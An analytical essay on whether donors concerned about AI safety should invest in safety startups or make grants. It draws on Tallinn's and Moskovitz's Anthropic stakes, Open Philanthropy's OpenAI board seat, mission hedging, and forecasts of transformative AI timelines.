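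DeepMind is a better precedent than Anthropic for other safety startups, since it sold after about four years at a price in the same range as those paid for the AI security companies. But Google was buying a team that could make AI more capable, and large companies compete fiercely for such teams. It is less clear what they would pay for a team that only studies AI's risks.

### Companies that may have made things worse

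Critics mainly object that safety-minded investors helped start another competitor in a race they wanted to slow down. If a new developer releases better models, its rivals hurry to catch up, which leaves less time to work out how to make the technology safe. Tallinn had the same worry when he invested.

Tallinn usually replies that Anthropic would have raised the same money elsewhere. Some critics answer that the money mattered less than the impression that people who cared about safety approved of the company. They say many of its first employees joined for that reason, and that talent accounts for much of what Anthropic is worth. A venture capitalist could have replaced Tallinn's cash but not his reputation. This is a good objection, and Tallinn has only partly answered it, since he says he doesn't know how much the investors' names helped with recruiting.

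Tallinn also says that, outside AI, he can't remember ever worrying that a startup might do more harm than good. He thinks venture capitalists tend to dismiss the danger from AI mainly because their experience has taught them that startups are nearly always good for the world.

By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his plan to steer AI companies from the inside had failed. He told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had delayed the release of its chatbot Claude for safety reasons. But he wasn't sure anybody should be doing such dangerous work.

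His view has hardened since then. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects human extinction within a few years if AI does not stay under human control (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He wants a moratorium on training new models, though people could keep using the current ones. He said the US government took a step in the right direction when it decided to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

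Anthropic's defence is that it goes more slowly than it could. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the company to a driver who could do 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 and uses the time to work out how to drive safely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives". Neither statement settles whether the investment did harm, because that depends on how fast and how carefully other developers would have gone without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

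The donor's test shows how much harm would be too much. Investing beats a grant only if d, the direct effect per dollar, is greater than 1 − q, where q is the worth of the returned money:

| Investment | q | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Series A, on the earlier assumptions | 104 | −103 |
| The same, if investors give away a tenth and a safety dollar does a tenth as much good as in 2021 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
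| A startup that returns 3x after eight years | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A direct effect of −103 could be possible because $124 million is a small sum next to the company it helped to start. Suppose that $1 billion of good safety grants in 2021 would have lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that the effect scales with the amount granted. Granting the $124 million would then have lowered the chance by about 0.01 points, and granting the returns would lower it by 1.29 points. If the investment caused Anthropic to exist, and Anthropic raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 1.28 points, then the investment did worse than a grant.

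Somebody who puts the total risk from AI at 10% or 20% could easily believe that one more leading developer adds about 1.3 points. If there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would have got going just as well without these investors, the threshold rises tenfold, to 12.8 points, which is much harder to believe. So the verdict on the Series A depends heavily on whether Tallinn is right that his money was replaceable.

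A small toolmaker probably can't do nearly as much damage as a frontier lab. But as the last row of the table shows, a startup with an ordinary return has to do some good directly just to match a grant, so any net harm would make it worse than the grant. A monitoring product could do net harm if it mainly leads firms to deploy AI agents that they would otherwise have considered too risky.

### Can a shareholder still criticise the company?

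Anyone who holds shares in an AI company loses money if new regulation or bad publicity lowers the price. Critics of safety-minded investing say that this makes shareholders go easy on the company, even if they don't notice. A private company can also leave an outspoken investor out of its next funding round. One person who turned down Anthropic's first round did so partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

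The problem extends to people who own no shares. A researcher whose funder has billions of dollars in Anthropic may hesitate to criticise the company, even if the funder wouldn't mind. The funder's policy work also becomes easier to dismiss. If a group funded with Anthropic money proposes a rule that would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, OpenAI can say the group is protecting its funder's investment, even if the rule is good.

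The two best-known investors have publicly supported slowing or pausing AI development. Tallinn called for the pause in 2023, when he had little prospect of selling his shares soon, and now supports a moratorium that could wipe out much of their value. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told The New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, as relayed in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). He said he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing".

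This is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, but it comes from two billionaires who can annoy people without much risk to themselves. A small organisation that depends on one funder is in a much weaker position, and if it decides not to publish a criticism, outsiders never find out.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* offers a milder example. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and is likely to handle much of the new money from AI fortunes, yet its chief executive said of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". This is weak evidence of independence, since Anthropic itself has supported government oversight.

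Investors can reduce the conflict by changing who benefits from the shares. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, although their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If it funds causes they care about, however, they still have a reason to want a high share price.

Coefficient Giving deals with the conflict of interest more thoroughly by giving its startup shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. But the returns then can't fund safety work, so a donor who wants to reuse them for that has to accept some conflict of interest. She can tell her grantees and the public what she owns, and she can let someone with no stake in the company decide on grants to its critics.

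The same conflict can arise with a small startup. A donor who funds a campaign to make testing of AI models compulsory, and owns part of a company that does such testing, will profit if the campaign wins. She may sincerely believe in the policy, but legislators will reasonably want to know about her shares.

### Gains that never reach a grantee

Even a huge return does not help AI safety until someone spends it on safety work. FTX's gain on Anthropic went to creditors, and the record does not link Tallinn's DeepMind money or anyone's Anthropic shares to a particular safety grant. DeepMind and Anthropic are therefore good evidence that M can be large, but almost no evidence about r, the share of returns that donors actually give again.

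FTX is an extreme case because its founder committed fraud. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, creditors could not claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares the way they clawed back grants from FTX's charitable fund. An honest donor with few debts can worry much less about clawbacks.

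Delay is a more ordinary problem. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some may not want to sell even then. Transformer found that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, apparently because many staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

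An investor who thinks that way always has a reason to wait another year, and waiting has looked wise every year so far. The founders could also change their minds altogether. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as revocable. A donor serious about recycling can decide in advance when she will sell, or put the shares into a charity before they become valuable.

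### The grant that bought a board seat

In 2017, Open Philanthropy instead granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only worked on reducing the risks.

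Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the main thing Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI for the seat was its endorsement. Donors had already pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so it hardly needed another 3% from Open Philanthropy, but the support of the leading safety funder would make it look like a safety organisation.

Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and no trouble hiring, and that a $1 billion pledge isn't the same as $1 billion in the bank. Hoffman answered that if the $30 million did make a difference, Open Philanthropy had helped expand an organisation that increased the danger. Buying shares in a frontier lab raises the same dilemma. If the money makes a difference to the lab, it also contributes to any harm the lab uses it to cause. Otherwise, the investment mostly improves the lab's reputation.

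Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He reportedly pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI changed as a result. People who know the grant well think OpenAI would have started without it and might have raised its next round of funding sooner. Supporters consider it one of Open Philanthropy's best grants because of the influence it gave the funder. Critics reply that speeding up the AI race even slightly could do enough harm to outweigh that benefit.

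The grant gave Open Philanthropy no claim on OpenAI's later value, which had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had no shares to sell in 2017, but suppose Open Philanthropy's $30 million had bought 3% of a $1 billion company, and dilution as heavy as Anthropic's had cut that stake to 13% of its original size. Open Philanthropy would now own about 0.4% of OpenAI, worth $3.3 billion on paper, or 111 times the grant.

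A charity still holds some of the value that the early donors gave up. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the business, a stake that would be worth over $200 billion at the same valuation. But the nonprofit decides how to spend that money, and Open Philanthropy has no right to direct any of it to AI safety.

Elon Musk, another early donor, sued over what OpenAI did with his money. According to Fortune (2026), one question was whether his dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust, which would have required them to use the money for its original purpose. Another was whether they had breached that trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control of the business. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not consider the trust claim.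 Musk said he would appeal. Donors who want a say in what happens if a nonprofit turns into a business should get a written agreement before they give.

Shares would have given Open Philanthropy a clearer financial claim, but not necessarily more influence. FTX had no votes at Anthropic despite investing $500 million. Anthropic invited some small investors to join its first round through a vehicle whose manager held the votes, so they would have had none either. But large early investors in startups often get board seats, so a donor who invests can sometimes get both a financial claim and influence.

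If OpenAI was speeding up the race, taking shares would not have made the $30 million less harmful either, because it would have paid for the same research. The shares would only have added a return to weigh against the harm. If a donor is going to fund a company anyway, that return is a strong reason to prefer equity to a grant.

Owning equity in OpenAI would have given Open Philanthropy a much larger conflict of interest. It already had personal ties to the lab. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The field's largest funder would also have had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI while deciding whether to fund OpenAI's critics.

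## Why not hold liquid investments and give later?

Reusing returns is a way of giving later, and a donor can do that without investing in a startup. She could hold an index fund and sell it on any trading day. A safety startup is therefore the better choice only if it makes up the difference through its direct effect, a higher return, or returns that arrive when money is most useful.

The hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell both listed and private shares in a hurry in July 2026. Citadel, a larger investment firm, agreed within 24 hours to take about $16 billion of the listed shares (李, *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*). The fund also offered part of its stake in Anthropic, which was still private, at a 20% discount. It could approach only firms that already held Anthropic shares, because Anthropic had to approve any transfer (Dina, 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*).

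The listed shares also sold at a discount, but a donor selling $1 million of an index fund would get the market price. That price may still be low on the day she needs the money. US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic listed, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

The table compares a startup with three liquid investments on the earlier assumptions: the donor waits eight years, pays no tax and gives away 80%, and a dollar given to AI safety then does 30% as much good as one given today. The world and Nasdaq rows are projected from the last ten years' returns, which may not continue.

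| What she holds | Multiple after eight years | Worth of the returned money | d the startup needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund growing 7% a year | 1.7x | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| World stock index, 12.0% a year | 2.5x | 0.59 | −0.13 |
| Nasdaq Composite, 17.2% a year | 3.6x | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Safety startup | 3x | 0.72 | |

All four are worth less than 1, so on these assumptions the grant is still the best alternative to the startup, and d still has to exceed 0.28. If a safety dollar keeps half its value instead of 30%, the startup's returns are worth 1.2 and the Nasdaq fund's 1.42, so holding the fund is better for her unless d is above 0.22.

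### Investing for return and granting for impact

Suppose a startup returns 2x on average, like the Norwegian angels' investments, while a world index fund returns 2.5x over the same years. The donor could put $800,000 into the fund and end up with the same $2 million, which leaves her $200,000 to grant today. Her $1 million in the startup therefore has to do more good directly than $200,000 of grants. In general, the startup can only be the best choice if

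d > 1 − (startup multiple ÷ liquid multiple)

The value of a future safety dollar doesn't appear in this formula because both plans deliver the same money on the same date. The rule is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't know how fast that value is falling. But it only sets a minimum, since granting everything now or keeping everything in the fund may be better still.

Separating investing from giving lets a donor choose from every organisation that needs a grant, including those that will never sell shares. She doesn't need to be good at picking startups, and she has no stake in a company that her grantees might want to criticise.

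A mixed investment can do the most good overall, even if a grant does more good directly and an index fund does more through later giving, because the same dollar does good in both ways. Suppose a dollar in the 2x startup does 60% as much good directly as a dollar granted now. On the earlier assumptions, the returned money adds 0.48, for a total of 1.08, compared with 1 for the grant and 0.59 for the world index fund.

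Investing in a startup is most plausibly better than holding liquid investments if the founders can't raise the money elsewhere and a company is the best way to do the work. The donor may also know the founders well enough to earn more than an index fund would.

### Having money when it does the most good

*When to diversify?* defines mission-correlated investing as investing "so as to have more money when money is more valuable". If M is the multiple and v is the value of a safety dollar, with no tax and everything given away, the returned money is worth

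E[M × v] = E[M] × E[v] + Cov(M, v)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if M tends to be high when v is high and negative if M tends to be high when v is low.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. An index fund returns 2.5x in both cases. A fund of AI shares returns 4x if progress is fast and 1x if it is slow, so it also averages 2.5x.

| When does a safety dollar do more good? | v if AI is fast | v if AI is slow | Worth of index fund | Worth of AI shares | Covariance for AI shares |
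|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When AI is fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.05 | +0.30 |
| No difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| When AI is slow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The 1.05 is the average of 4 × 0.5 and 1 × 0.1. The AI shares could match the index fund with an average of as little as 1.8x if safety money does more good when AI progresses quickly, but they would need about 4.2x if it does more good when AI progresses slowly.

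Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, built the first model of mission hedging for charitable endowments and named the strategy. Ordinary investors spread their money across many firms to remove the risk in any one of them, but a foundation that fights a harmful activity can use that risk by holding extra shares in a company that profits from the activity. The model shows that the foundation may benefit from these extra shares, but a donor still has to work out how many to hold.

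*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extends the idea to other causes, including AI. The strategy assumes efficient markets, in which a small donor's purchase of shares doesn't help the company do more harm. Hillebrandt prefers companies that cause the problem to companies whose profits merely tend to rise with it. So a health charity would do better to hold shares in tobacco companies than in medical device makers, because device sales can rise even when health is good.

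The weak point is that a worse problem doesn't necessarily make a dollar more useful. Commenters on Hillebrandt's essay pointed out that a growing problem can become harder to solve, or can attract so much new funding that one donor's money matters less. An AI scandal could also be a sign of greater dangers ahead while lowering the developers' share prices, so the donor would have less money just as her cause became more urgent.

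In an interview with the American Economic Association, Roth Tran called the approach "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and said she was not arguing against divestment in general.

### AI shares and safety startups as hedges

Tallinn treats AI shares as a hedge because he thinks AI safety needs his giving more in worlds where AI moves faster. But the formula depends only on what a dollar achieves, which could be less in those worlds if fast progress leaves too little time to hire anyone.

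Tallinn also concedes that investing in startups and giving away the returns works badly if AI arrives very soon, because he can't sell the shares in time. Listed AI shares solve that problem, but it's unclear whether money will be useful if AI arrives that soon.

Dickens tried to measure the benefit of mission hedging in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using industry revenue, benchmark scores and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These suggested that the pace of AI progress has a standard deviation between 4% and 20%. A simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. A custom contract that paid out based on AI progress would track it better but would probably cost too much.

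Those numbers imply a modest benefit. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If the value of a safety dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, and AI shares have a standard deviation of 30% a year, the benefit is between 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.04 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or roughly 0.4% to 1.8% a year. Over eight years, this adds 3% to 15% to the value of the returned money, compared with 40% in the two-scenario example.

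Under most of the assumptions Dickens tried, a donor would do better with an ordinary well-balanced portfolio and some leverage (investing borrowed money as well as her own) than by holding AI shares as a hedge. She may still want AI shares if she expects a high return from them.

A safety startup is probably a worse hedge than shares in a big AI company, because its success depends more on its own team, its product and luck. If the startup sells a lot, that means companies are already paying for some safety work, so the donor's extra dollar may achieve less. She also can't sell her startup shares as soon as she notices that AI is speeding up.

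### How much risk should a donor take?

*Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (Christiano, 2013) argues that a small donor has reason to care about financial risk, even though her tenth million does about as much good as her first. Other donors own many of the same shares, so if hers lose 10% of their value, theirs probably do too, and the whole cause has less to spend.

The risk a donor should accept therefore depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful to the whole cause, however small her own contribution is. Christiano still thinks donors should hold risky assets such as shares. Even if each doubling of a cause's money did only as much good as the last, the historical returns on shares would more than make up for their risk.

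Christiano's reasoning implies that a risk is much less worrying if other donors don't share it. Suppose other donors' money will either triple or stay the same, with equal probability, and a safety dollar does a third as much good if it triples. A donor who invests a dollar in the same assets ends up with either three dollars worth a third each or one dollar worth 1, so she gets 1 either way. If she instead invests it in a startup with the same odds, but whose success is unrelated to theirs, she gets back two dollars on average. A safety dollar is worth two thirds on average, so her return is worth 1.33 on average.

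One advantage of startups is that their risks can be largely independent of other donors' investments. *Against much financial risk tolerance* disputes many of the usual arguments for unusually risky charitable portfolios, but it makes a case for small donors to take more of this independent risk, and gives startups as an example. Safety startups only partly qualify, because a slump in AI could hurt many of them along with the other donors' shares. Independence also doesn't raise the average return, so it doesn't make up for a startup being overpriced.

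### The argument for selling Anthropic shares

Many safety donors already own, or expect to receive, a lot of Anthropic equity. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for donors concerned with the long-run future, argued in *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy* (2026) that holders should sell most of it as soon as they can and reinvest the money. Anthropic had not yet gone public at the time.

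The main reason was that other investments could earn more, mostly through leverage. The second reason was that these donors own too much of one company. Stein-Perlman thought the higher return mattered about five times as much as the concentration, though some colleagues disagreed.

In an earlier version of the argument, a donor who invested very well, very aggressively and without paying tax until superintelligence arrived could multiply her expected share of the world's wealth by 400. The argument's proponent called this figure unstable. It depends on AI companies growing from 4% to 60% of world wealth, a factor of 15. Leverage and better investment choices would have to supply the remaining factor of about 27.

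Leverage increases the chance that an investor loses everything even if events differ only slightly from what she expected. If she borrows $3 for every $1 of her own, a 25% fall in the shares wipes out her money, and a later recovery doesn't help if the lender has already made her sell.

Another limit is that a small fund's strategy may not work for donors with hundreds of billions of dollars between them, because their purchases would push up prices. Some of the growth will also come from private companies that outsiders can't invest in early. Our donor's $1 million is too small to move prices, but she may not be able to get into the best funds.

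High returns are hard to predict. MacAskill expects very large gains from AI investments, but a commenter on Manifund's reply to him wrote that if such gains were obvious, more people would already be buying the shares. The commenter owned as many AI investments as possible and still did not treat their returns as known.

Situational Awareness, one of the funds Stein-Perlman named as an alternative to Anthropic shares, gained 439% in the first half of 2026. But it had borrowed about $3 or more for each $1 of its own, according to 赵's *“AI股神”崩盘记*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. When AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral and it had to sell.

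The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). A donor who put in $1 million at the start of January would have had about $1.9 million by the end of September. If she had invested at the end of June instead, she would have had $350,000. Neither figure includes the further fall in AI shares in October.

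People disagree about how much of the surviving gain came from Anthropic. One commenter inferred that the fund had lost nearly everything it had invested outside Anthropic. Stein-Perlman thought this was basically wrong, because the Anthropic stake was reportedly only $5 billion of the $45 billion the fund held before the crash.

None of this means donors should keep their Anthropic shares. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic was three to five times as risky as a broad index fund, and two to three times as risky as an AI fund without leverage. A donor can reduce this concentration risk without borrowing by selling Anthropic shares and buying something safer.

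Some also worried that investing in aggressive AI funds does more harm than holding Anthropic shares, for example by financing better chips. Stein-Perlman thinks betting on the big AI companies has a negligible effect on the rate of progress. This is easy to believe for listed shares, since the money usually goes to another investor and not to the company, but it is less clear for a fund that also finances private firms.

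### When many donors own the same shares

Informal guesses put the money that will eventually be available for AI safety giving at $40 billion to $100 billion at 2026 valuations, most of it in Anthropic shares. If those shares make up 70% of the total and their price fell from $83 to $20, the field would lose 53% of its future money even if every other asset held its value. Several large funders would have to cut their plans in the same month, so even a nonprofit with grants from all of them would depend on Anthropic's share price.

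Money from a donor with other assets would then be unusually valuable. If Anthropic soared instead, her money would matter less, because other safety donors would have plenty. She therefore has a reason to own assets they don't, even at a slightly lower return. Mission hedging has the same problem when many donors do it. Christiano points out that donors who support the same cause and make the same bet should care how their returns move together, and that as a group they want to diversify.

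Holding Anthropic shares could still be right if the company's success made safety money more useful. Donors might get better access to its models and be able to fund safety research done by AI. But if Anthropic were leading, it might also do the easiest safety work itself, which would leave less for donors to achieve. Stein-Perlman judged the net effect on the investment decision to be negligible.

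Selling has a cost too. Stein-Perlman got a rough estimate from an AI model that selling shares amounting to 10% of the company over the six months after the listing might lower the price by about 8%. Investors could also lose confidence if they saw the founders selling. But an 8% loss is small compared with the fall from $83 to $20, and holders who plan to give the money away will have to sell eventually.

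The donor with $1 million and no Anthropic shares faces the opposite choice, which is whether to buy AI shares now. The field already has too much money in them, and she would be adding more. A world index fund would spread her money more widely, although the biggest technology companies make up a good part of that too.

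## How does the arrival date of transformative AI change the choice?

A donor who waits for an exit is betting that her money will come back before people have either made AI safe or permanently lost control of it. Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of very powerful AI range from 2027 to after 2050. Her choice depends more on which forecast she believes than on whether startups return 2x or 3x.

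### A constant yearly risk

In the simplest case, the chance that safety money stops being useful is the same every year. If that chance is 15%, a dollar keeps 85% of its expected value after one year and 27% after eight (0.85^8 = 0.27).

| Yearly chance that money stops being useful | Value left after 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years | Yearly return needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
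| 2% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 5.3% |
| 15% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 42.9% |

At 15% a year, the donor needs an annual return slightly higher than either American venture funds or the Nasdaq earned over the last ten years. A dollar granted in eight years is then worth 0.27 of a dollar granted now. If her startup returns 3x after eight years and she gives away 80%, the returned money is worth 3 × 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.65 of an immediate grant, so the startup's direct effect has to exceed 0.35 of that grant's value for investing to be the better choice.

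The earlier examples assumed that a safety dollar loses 14.0% of its value each year. A 14.0% yearly chance of reaching the deadline would cause that loss by itself. If safety dollars also become less useful for other reasons, the earlier examples overstated the value of waiting.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasters disagree about the date and forecast different events. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows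 AI development on purpose.

These forecasters change their minds quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The biggest reason for the November change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

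Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published only five days after METR, in response to a result that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. They may be right, but a donor shouldn't treat 2027 as settled.

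The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in November 2030. The main criteria, according to Longterm Wiki, are that one system passes a Turing test, has robotic abilities and scores well on tests of knowledge and programming. AI could transform research without meeting the robotics criterion, so this milestone may come later than the one that matters to a donor.

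The latest dates come from an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

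When asked about AI's impact, the same experts gave an average 35% chance that it would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans in importance by 2040. That question is closer to what donors mean by transformative AI than a test of office work is, and the answers imply an earlier date.

Recent AI progress is a reason to distrust forecasts that transformative AI will arrive late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions and found that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had mostly expected less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds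 of other important open problems. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they underestimated AI's abilities more than the speed of its economic effects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates and that none is especially reliable.

### The chance that an exit comes in time

The donor can turn each forecast into the chance that the milestone is still ahead when her shares pay out. The table counts from the end of 2026 and needs some assumptions:

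- For the expert panel, it spreads the risk evenly up to 2039 or 2040.
- For Metaculus, it takes the later part of the curve from an older snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which gave a 25% chance of arrival after April 2038.
- For Lifland and colleagues, it takes a 50% chance before 2028 and adds an invented 20% chance in each later year.

The last column shows what a 3x return after eight years is worth if the donor gives away 80% and only the deadline reduces the value of her money.

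| Forecast | Exit after 5 years is in time | After 8 years | After 12 years | Worth of the returned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, AGI | 92% | 87% | 81% | 2.1 |
| Expert panel, AI as important as agriculture | 86% | 78% | 69% | 1.9 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 45% | 34% | 23% | 0.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues, extended | 20% | 10% | 4% | 0.25 |

If the experts are right about when transformative AI will arrive, investing in a startup does more good than making a grant, even if the startup's work has no direct effect. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the startup's work has to do at least three quarters as much good as a grant for investing to be as good a choice.

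A donor who is unsure which forecast to trust should average the chances that each one gives of an exit coming in time, rather than averaging the dates. Suppose she gives equal weight to the AGI forecasts from the panel, Metaculus, and Lifland and colleagues. An exit after eight years then has a 44% chance of coming in time, and the returned money is worth about 1.05 times as much as a grant made now. But two thirds of that value comes from the panel's late dates. Her investment is therefore mostly a bet that AI arrives late, and she needs to consider how useful her money would be in that case.

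### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

If AI comes later, many more people will have time to work on making it safe. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that work aimed at early arrival therefore deserves more weight than the probability of early arrival alone suggests. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. So if a problem will receive ten times as much work, one more unit of work adds about a tenth as much to the chance of solving it.

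Cotton-Barratt used median guesses from a few colleagues to compare work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. They guessed that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that it was 1.5 times as clear what would help, and that the early problem would receive a tenth as much work. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

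In a second model, work done today attracts more work later, and this growth continues until AI arrives. The comparison used only the likelihoods and the amount of work people had already done, which was three times larger for late arrival. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favoured late arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models' answers.

The guesses are more than a decade old, and most of the forecasts above now make early arrival far more likely than 0.22 implies. If the two periods are equally likely and nothing else changes, the two answers become 15 and 3, and work on early arrival comes out ahead in both models.

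A grant made today can help whether transformative AI comes early or late, while money that an investor gets back in eight years helps only if AI comes late. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and a dollar granted today does 3 units of good if AI comes early and 1 unit if it comes late, for an average of 2. A dollar that arrives in eight years does nothing in the early case and 1 unit in the late case, for an average of 0.5. The investor therefore needs a 4x return to match the grant. If she considered only the 50% chance that the money arrives too late, she would conclude that 2x is enough.

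### Models of how fast to spend

Several researchers have tried to calculate how fast the whole field should spend its money. Trammell models a patient philanthropist, who cares about good done in the distant future as much as good done now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes the main assumptions as a constant interest rate, diminishing returns to spending and a low discount rate that allows for existential risk.

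Under these assumptions, a standard result from economics is that the donor should spend the same share of her money every year:

x = r − (r − δ)/η

Here r is the yearly investment return, δ is roughly the yearly chance that money stops being useful, and η describes how quickly the benefit of extra spending diminishes. If η is 1, each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount of good. The investment return then cancels out and the formula reduces to x = δ, so a donor who faces a 1% yearly risk spends 1% of their money each year, and one who faces a 15% risk spends 15%.

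If returns to spending diminish more slowly, the donor may do best to spend nothing now. With η = 0.5, a 7% return and a 1% risk, the formula gives a spending rate of −5% a year, so she should save everything. She would then never fund any work, like the foundation that keeps its money invested and never treats a patient. With a 15% risk instead, she should spend 23% a year. Much of the case for patience therefore depends on assuming a low risk, and that assumption fails if transformative AI will arrive soon.

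The formula also assumes that the risk never changes, whereas AI forecasts concentrate it around certain dates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens models AGI as arriving on a single, unknown date. One decision-maker controls all the money and chooses once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research it will take to make AGI safe. If the research falls short, everyone dies. Otherwise, the donors can enjoy whatever money is left, with each doubling of that amount adding the same benefit.

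Spending early makes the research more likely to be ready in time. Waiting lets the money grow, so donors can buy more research and have more left over. If the median arrival date for AGI is around 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% of the money a year in the decades around the median date, and less after that. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade.

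Those rates are low mostly because leftover money has value in Dickens's model. In an earlier draft it had none, and the donors spent much faster, sometimes everything in a single decade. That draft is closer to the priorities of a donor who cares only about safety. In the current model, money also turns into research instantly at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The model's ten-year steps are too long to show whether she should give in 2027 or 2030.

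Cook and Corlouer removed the reward for leftover money. Their single funder tries only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, and can spend on research or on influence over AI developers and policy. If influence is left out, the simplest version of the model is

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) × S(R(t)) dt

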